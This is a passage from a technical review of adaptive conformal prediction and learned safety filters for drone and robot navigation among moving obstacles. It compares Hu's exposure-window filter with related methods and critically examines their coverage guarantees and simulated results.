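where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use δ = 10% and γ = 0.005, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. Nine successes cancel out one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If δₜ drops below zero, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss, so δₜ rises again. This limits how far the misses can get ahead of the target. After T predictions, the average miss rate differs from δ by at most

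(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT),

which is about 181/T with these values. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 predictions, or half an hour at ten predictions per second.

We can infer little about any single moment from the average. A method that predicted the whole street nine times and an empty region the tenth time would also meet the 10% target. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock market volatility, where it kept its coverage near 90% even through the 2008 financial crisis. A badly timed miss is worse for a robot than for a volatility forecast, and a robot cannot plan around an infinite region. Robots therefore need a version that caps the region's size, but the proof no longer holds once the region reaches that cap.

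### A filter around a learned flight policy

Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, adjusts an acceleration limit for obstacles in this way. The ego agent is a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It flies with NavRL, a navigation policy trained with reinforcement learning. Hu froze the policy, so that it no longer changes, and placed a safety filter around it. The filter runs 62 times per second:

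1. It simulates NavRL's proposal followed by a backup manoeuvre, over a horizon of 2.19 seconds.
2. It accepts this plan if the drone avoids all walls and predicted regions until it reaches a safe terminal state, and then stays in that state.
3. If the plan fails, the filter checks whether a backup manoeuvre passes on its own.
4. If nothing passes, the drone continues with the last plan that did.

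The filter tracks up to five obstacles within the sensors' 4-metre range. A plan must also stay close enough to its starting point that no obstacle from outside the tracked area could reach the drone.

Whether a terminal state is safe depends on how the obstacles behave, and Hu examines two assumptions. The first is that obstacles yield, meaning they never hit a stopped drone, so the drone can safely hover anywhere away from walls. This assumption turns passive safety into a guarantee against collisions, but only by ruling out the collisions that passive safety allows, such as a cyclist looking at a phone and riding into a stopped drone.

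Under the second assumption, obstacles never yield, so the drone is safe only in a zone that no traffic enters, such as a bay beside a corridor. The filter receives a map of the area that traffic may use, and the guarantee no longer applies if an obstacle leaves this area. The drone also needs a safe zone within reach, which a crowded square may not have.

### The time until the drone is safe

For an obstacle at position c with velocity v, the predicted region at time t is the intersection of two shapes:

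- a disc around c whose radius is the obstacle's top speed multiplied by t
- a capsule around the line from c to c + v·t, with a radius of ½·a·t²

Hu adds margins for sensor noise, for the sizes of the drone and the obstacle, and for errors in the simulated flight. Hu uses the same acceleration term as SPOT, but the capsule surrounds the whole line, while SPOT's disc surrounds only its far end. An obstacle that brakes without turning therefore stays inside the capsule, however small the acceleration bound a is. The bound is needed for obstacles that turn, reverse or speed up.

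The regions matter only until the drone reaches the safe terminal state, a period Hu calls the exposure window. After that, the drone is assumed to be safe wherever the obstacles go. The plan provably causes no collision if every tracked obstacle stays inside its region during the exposure window and the noise and error margins hold.

The table shows the acceleration term, ½·a·t², at three times. In the crowd simulation, the drone needed 1.24 seconds to stop. With adjusted bounds and traffic that does not yield, it needed 1.51 seconds on average to reach a safe zone. The whole horizon is 2.19 seconds.

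| Acceleration bound | 1.24 s | 1.51 s | 2.19 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.77 m | 1.14 m | 2.40 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.38 m | 0.57 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.25 m/s² | 0.19 m | 0.29 m | 0.60 m |

The corridors in the simulation are 2 to 3 metres wide. With a bound of 1 m/s², the capsule is 4.8 metres wide at the end of the horizon and blocks the corridor. At 1.24 seconds it is 1.5 metres wide, which leaves a gap in a 3-metre corridor, though the sizes of the drone and the obstacle reduce that gap. The capsule's width is proportional to the bound and to the square of the time, so halving the time narrows it more than halving the bound.

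### How a miss changes the bound

After accepting a plan, the filter monitors each tracked obstacle until the plan's exposure window ends. It then computes the smallest acceleration bound that would have covered the observed motion. For example, if an obstacle is 0.3 metres off its predicted line after one second, the required bound is 0.6 m/s², ignoring noise. If the current bound is 0.5 m/s², this counts as a miss because the required bound is larger.

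The filter updates the bound q by

q ← q + η(m − δ),

and keeps the result between 0 and 1 m/s². Here m is the share of the completed observations that were misses, δ is the target miss rate, and η is the step size.

For the crowd, Hu set δ to 0.25% and η to 0.05. An update with no misses then lowers the bound by 0.000125 m/s², and an update in which every observation is a miss raises it by about 0.05 m/s². Lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 m/s² takes 4,000 updates with no misses, or just over a minute with one such update per control step.

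For traffic that does not yield, Hu used δ = 1% and η = 0.5. A miss can now raise the bound by 0.495 m/s², and 99 updates without a miss, or 1.6 seconds, undo this increase. So if an obstacle moves steadily for several seconds and then reverses, the bound has already dropped when the reversal begins. Hu counts the quick drop as an advantage because it lets the drone pass between reversals, but it also makes the prediction least reliable when the obstacle turns back.

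The filter keeps one bound for obstacles slower than 0.5 m/s and another for faster ones. A slow obstacle can suddenly set off, and this may be because it had stopped for the drone and the drone has left. The filter can respond to this effect of the drone on people's behaviour because it keeps learning from the drone's flights. With a single shared bound, the many steady, fast obstacles in the crowd pulled the bound down, and 59% of the observations of slow obstacles were misses. With separate bounds, the one for slow obstacles stayed at 1 m/s² until there was evidence for lowering it.

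### Results with obstacles that yield

In the simulated crowd, NavRL alone completed 95.5% of its flights and had 39 collisions. With the filter and a fixed worst-case bound of 1 m/s², it had no collisions, but its completion rate fell to 83.1%. The adjusted bound raised the completion rate to 95.6%, still without a collision.

The crowd shows the method at its best, as the completion rates in Hu's five scenes make clear:

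| Scene | NavRL alone | Worst-case bound | Adjusted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 95.5% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
| Crossing | 91.4% | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| Open space | 88.0% | 62.7% | 57.5% |
| Pursuit | 82.5% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Corridor | 32.0% | 18.1% | 20.4% |

In open space, the adjusted bound did worse than the worst-case bound. In the pursuit and corridor scenes, it recovered only a small part of the performance lost by adding the filter. The filter prevented all collisions in the five scenes, whereas NavRL alone had between 39 and 411 per scene.

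Hu also trained a neural network to propose better backup manoeuvres than simple braking. In the crowd, the network raised the completion rate by less than one percentage point. A drone that can stop anywhere gains little from dodging, and in 1.24 seconds it cannot move far enough sideways to get around the worst-case region.

The term "worst case" applies only to this simulation. SPOT had to raise the same limit for some pedestrians on the test drives near Munich, and a real crowd would probably exceed it more often than Hu's simulated crowd does.

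### Results with traffic that does not yield

The learned backup matters much more when the drone has to reach a refuge. The network proposes several manoeuvres, such as flying on, moving sideways into a bay or retreating, and each ends with the drone braking in a safe zone. Hu trained the network with many acceleration bounds and rewarded it for progress and for reaching safety quickly. Errors in the network do not weaken the guarantee, because the filter checks each manoeuvre before the drone may use it.

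The four test scenes include a corridor with a shuttle moving back and forth, crossing traffic, and obstacles that stop and start or suddenly change their motion. Hu also tested a reactive shield based on ORCA, the collision avoidance rule from the previous section. The shield corrects the next command if an obstacle comes too close, but it doesn't check whether the drone can still reach safety afterwards.

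| Method | Flights completed | Collisions | Plans with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavRL alone | 76.22% | 137 | – |
| Reactive shield, radius 0.40 m | 92.01% | 46 | – |
| Reactive shield, radius 0.60 m | 97.22% | 10 | – |
| Fixed bound of 1 m/s², learned backup | 0.69% | 0 | 0.31% |
| Fixed bound of 0.25 m/s², simple backup | 54.69% | 0 | 40.12% |
| Bound fitted in advance, learned backup | 13.19% | 0 | 0.52% |
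| Adjusted bound, simple backup | 38.54% | 0 | – |
| Adjusted bound, learned backup, whole horizon checked | 48.44% | 0 | 33.29% |
| Adjusted bound, learned backup | 75.69% | 0 | 17.02% |

With the worst-case bound, the drone almost never got through, even with the learned backup. Adjusting the bound during operation left gaps in the predicted traffic, and the learned backup allowed the drone to use them. In the corridor with the shuttle, simple braking never succeeded because it could not steer the drone into the bay. Checking the whole horizon instead of only the exposure window lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points.

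Sudden reversals in the fitting data raised the bound fitted in advance to 0.68 m/s² for fast obstacles and 0.96 m/s² for slow ones. With these values, the drone completed 52.8% of its flights in the corridor with the shuttle and none in the other three scenes. The bound adjusted during operation is high only for a while after each reversal.

In a simpler two-dimensional simulation, 78.06% of flights were completed with a fixed bound of 0.5 m/s² and 82.22% with the adjusted bound, a much smaller difference than in three dimensions. Hu attributes the larger difference in three dimensions to the drone's delay in tilting, which requires wider margins and leaves less room in the corridors.

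The reactive shield competes well with Hu's filter despite its simplicity. The reported percentages and collision counts fit a total of 576 flights per method. On that basis, the shield with the larger radius completed 560 flights and had 10 collisions, while Hu's filter completed 436 flights and had none. The filter therefore completed about 12 fewer flights for each collision it avoided. That is worthwhile if the obstacles are people, but less clearly so for a light drone among empty boxes. Increasing the shield's radius from 0.40 to 0.60 metres reduced collisions and raised the completion rate. Hu tested no larger radius in these scenes, so a larger one might have done better.

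Hu argues that a reactive shield can lead the drone into an inevitable collision state, and a wider radius does not rule this out.

### What the long-run guarantee covers

Two guarantees are involved. The first is the proof for a single plan, which requires every tracked obstacle to stay inside its region. The second concerns how often the observations contradict the bound. Over T updates, the average miss rate is at most

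δ + (1 − q₁)/(ηT) + U/T,

where q₁ is the first bound and U counts the updates in which the new bound would have exceeded 1 m/s² and the filter cut it off there. The proof adds up all the changes to q. Since q stays between 0 and 1, the increases can exceed the decreases only by a limited amount, unless the cut-off discards some of the increase.

The last term weakens the guarantee when obstacles accelerate harder than 1 m/s², because the filter cannot use a larger region. A large step size has the same effect. If q is 0.6 and every observation is a miss, the rule gives 1.095 and triggers the cut-off, even if a bound of 0.7 would have been enough.

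In the scenes without yielding, the cut-off applied to about 19% of the accepted plans. If it applied to a similar share of updates, the formula gives an upper limit of about 20% for the average miss rate. The measured rate was 10.02%, which is within this limit but about ten times the target of 1%. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the filter counts an obstacle that leaves the sensor range as covered if no miss had been recorded for it before.

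The miss rate for whole plans was higher still, at 17.02%, because a plan counts as a miss if even one obstacle leaves its region. Most of these misses had no effect on the drone because it had already replaced the plan by the time the obstacle left its region. The drone replaced its plan every 1.7 steps on average, or about every 27 milliseconds, while the exposure window covered 89 steps.

Hu therefore also counted the misses on steps the drone actually flew, which came to 0.093%. If this is a share of steps, a full 30-second flight of 1,860 steps would have one or two misses. None of the misses led to a collision, because an obstacle can leave its region without moving towards the drone.

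The low figure of 0.093% depends on the drone finding a new plan at almost every step, which it did more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, it had to continue with an older plan, whose later predictions are less reliable. An unexpected move by an obstacle can invalidate the old prediction and block every new plan at the same time. The figure includes such cases from these four scenes, but it may not hold for others.

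The absence of collisions is not strong evidence for the adjusted bound either. The fixed bound of 0.25 m/s² also led to none, although 40% of its plans contained a miss. Even with no collisions in 576 independent flights, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence, or one in 200 flights. Hu acknowledges that the collision-free record is "a statistical outcome rather than an unconditional guarantee". All flights were simulated, and Hu leaves tests with a real drone to future work.

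### Learning from an obstacle's recent motion

The same kind of feedback can adjust the prediction regions directly, without a physical model of the obstacle. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) adjust the radius around each prediction from a trajectory predictor, separately for every look-ahead step. The error of a prediction for five steps ahead is known only five steps later, so each radius responds with its own delay.

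Their guarantee applies to average coverage one step ahead and assumes that the planner always finds a solution. Dixit and colleagues also discuss limiting the region to what is physically possible, which handles infinite radii much as Hu's cap does. A later paper, *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2026), combines a global planner for long routes with a local planner that uses adaptive conformal prediction and reacts to forecast errors.

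In *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a filter to estimate another vehicle's current acceleration and path curvature from its measured position and speed. They then fit a zonotope, a symmetric polygon built from a few line segments, around the last five estimates and add a small margin. A reachability analysis computes where the vehicle could go if its acceleration and curvature stayed within this set.

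With a time step of 0.2 seconds, the five estimates cover about one second of driving. The set is small during a steady turn and grows when the driver starts a new manoeuvre. This keeps the predicted regions much smaller than they would be with a fixed set of all inputs, but there is no formal guarantee that they cover a change of behaviour.

Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues tested the method on one simulated vehicle that drove for 30 seconds. The estimated set contained 90% of the observed inputs, and 89.13% of the 1,500 predicted regions contained the vehicle. The average hides a steady decline with the look-ahead time:

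| Look-ahead time | Regions that contained the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 100% |
| 0.8 s | 93.33% |
| 1.2 s | 87.33% |
| 1.6 s | 81.33% |
| 2.0 s | 76.67% |

Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues consider errors further ahead in the prediction uncritical because the method updates its predictions before the vehicle gets that far. This holds if the ego agent can always find a new plan, but a fail-safe manoeuvre has to remain safe even when it can't. A car that needs two seconds to stop would rely on regions that are wrong almost a quarter of the time. Hu makes a similar argument about replanning but measured the misses on the steps the drone flew. No such figure exists for the zonotope method because it has not yet been connected to a planner.

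### Adjusting the filter, or only the scene

The remaining two approaches use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a safety value that is positive if the ego agent can still avoid every forbidden state and negative if it cannot. Computing the exact values takes too long for complex systems, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them.

A network's errors are likely to be larger in situations that were rare in its training. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore adjusts the filter's threshold instead of a bound on the obstacles. Before each action, the network estimates how safe the result will be. The filter lets the task policy act only if this estimate meets the threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned safe policy. One step later, the filter compares the estimate with the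 value it computes from the new observation. It raises the threshold if the network has recently overestimated safety.

In the long run, the task policy leads to a safety value below the chosen margin in no more than a user-set share of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. The network computes the safety value, so if it assigns a safe value to a dangerous state, the error may not show up in either the estimate or the later comparison. The safe policy also has no certificate of its own.

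In the first test, a simulated car had to steer around two fixed obstacles using images from above. Over runs of about 600 steps, the adjusted threshold reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 1.2 to zero, compared with a fixed threshold. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, it reduced them from 3.4 to 2.4. In the second test, which also included movable cubes, the differences were larger:

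| Policy | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adjusted threshold, 50% limit | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adjusted threshold, 10% limit | 19.9 | 0.80 |

A step counts as unsafe here if the network gives it a low value, even if there is no collision. Unsafe steps were up to seven times rarer with the adjusted threshold than with the fixed one, but both filters prevented most of the task from being completed. Neither test involved people or vehicles with intentions of their own, so the results do not show how well the method works when its predictions of them are wrong.

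*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) keeps the obstacle bounds fixed, and only the observed positions, velocities and number of obstacles change during operation. A solver computes the safety value for one robot and one pedestrian, assuming the pedestrian makes the worst possible move within the bounds. This takes about ten seconds, and training a network on the result takes five and a half minutes. During operation, the robot evaluates the network for each nearby pedestrian and combines the values into one that is never higher than the lowest.

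The network's output has the form

h = c − r, with r ≥ 0,

where c is the current clearance to the pedestrian and r is a learned correction for the motion to come. Since h can never exceed c, the network cannot classify a state as safe if the robot already overlaps a pedestrian. This holds however badly the network has learned r, but it is a modest guarantee. If r is too small, the robot may consider a state safe even though a collision has become unavoidable. Two pedestrians can also block the robot together when it could have avoided either of them alone.

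Derajić tested the method among simulated pedestrians who did not avoid the robot, with 100 runs for each crowd size. A ground robot that could not stop succeeded in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best competing planner succeeded in 64% of runs with 15 pedestrians. A quadrotor succeeded in every run with 5 pedestrians and in about 91% with 20.

In some of the failures, pedestrians turned more sharply than the model allowed. The ground robot's model limited pedestrians to 0.35 radians per second, at which a right-angle turn takes four and a half seconds. People regularly turn faster than that, and because the bounds are fixed, the method would not adapt after a faster turn. The quadrotor's model allowed pedestrians an acceleration of 1 m/s² along each axis, similar to Hu's maximum.

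Unlike Hu, Derajić also flew a real drone. A small quadrotor passed five other moving drones without a collision, while two filters with hand-designed safety functions failed in the same scenario. The learned safety value briefly became negative during the flight, but the distance margin around the obstacles prevented contact. Derajić presents the flight as a demonstration, because one flight is not enough for a statistical comparison.
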